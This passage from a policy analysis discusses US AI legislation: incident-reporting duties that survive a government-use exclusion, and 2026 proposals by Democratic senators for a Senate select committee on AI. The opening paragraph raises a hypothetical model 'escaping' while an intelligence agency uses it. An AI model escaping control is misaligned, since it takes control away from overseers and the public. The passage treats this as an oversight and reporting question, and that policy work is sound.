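Some duties would still apply despite the exclusion, because a loss of control and unauthorized access to a model's weights are reportable incidents whether or not they involve a catastrophic risk. If a model escaped while an intelligence agency was using it, a developer that knew of the escape would still have to tell the Under Secretary. A clearer law would exclude the government's operations but not the model's own failures. For secret uses, the agency's inspector general and the intelligence committees of Congress could check that the agency had tested the model as thoroughly as a private developer would have to.

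### Divided oversight in Congress

In Congress, AI bills are spread across many committees. By January 2026, about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in the current Congress had fallen under the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. According to Kraus, the next two committees had 16 and 9 percent, leaving more than a third for the rest.

Dividing oversight among congressional committees brings in expertise from different fields, but it can also weaken oversight. The Commerce Committee may know a developer's business well without seeing the intelligence about who is trying to steal its models, while the Intelligence Committee may see that intelligence without knowing the business well. An agency can also tell each committee only what that committee wants to hear. Answering to too many committees can also burden an agency. In 2004, the commission on the September 11 attacks complained that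 Homeland Security's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees.

Several Democratic senators therefore want a select committee, which concentrates on one subject. In September 2026, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to create one at the start of the next Congress, with bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on September 29 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

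After the November elections, the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader and proposed a select committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to create AI safeguards quickly (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

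Gallego emphasized that both parties should share the committee's leadership, while Hickenlooper also presented the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That aim could make Republicans less willing to cooperate, and Democrats would probably need their votes. The Senate can create a committee without the House or the president, but opponents can normally block the resolution unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Hickenlooper estimated in his letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats.

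The committee's powers would also be contentious. Hickenlooper wants it to "complement" the existing committees. If it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, those committees would keep control of their bills, and a determined chair could block a bill. Giving it authority over legislation would take power from senators who already have it, and the new committee would need time to hire staff when Democrats hope to move quickly.

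The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, offers a workable compromise. It can handle legislation, and it reserves seats for members of four other committees, including Armed Services and Judiciary. An AI committee could reserve seats for members of Commerce, Intelligence, Armed Services, Homeland Security and Judiciary. It could also receive every emergency order and incident report, while the existing committees kept joint control over major bills. At least one group of senators would then see the same evidence as the executive branch's cross-agency body.
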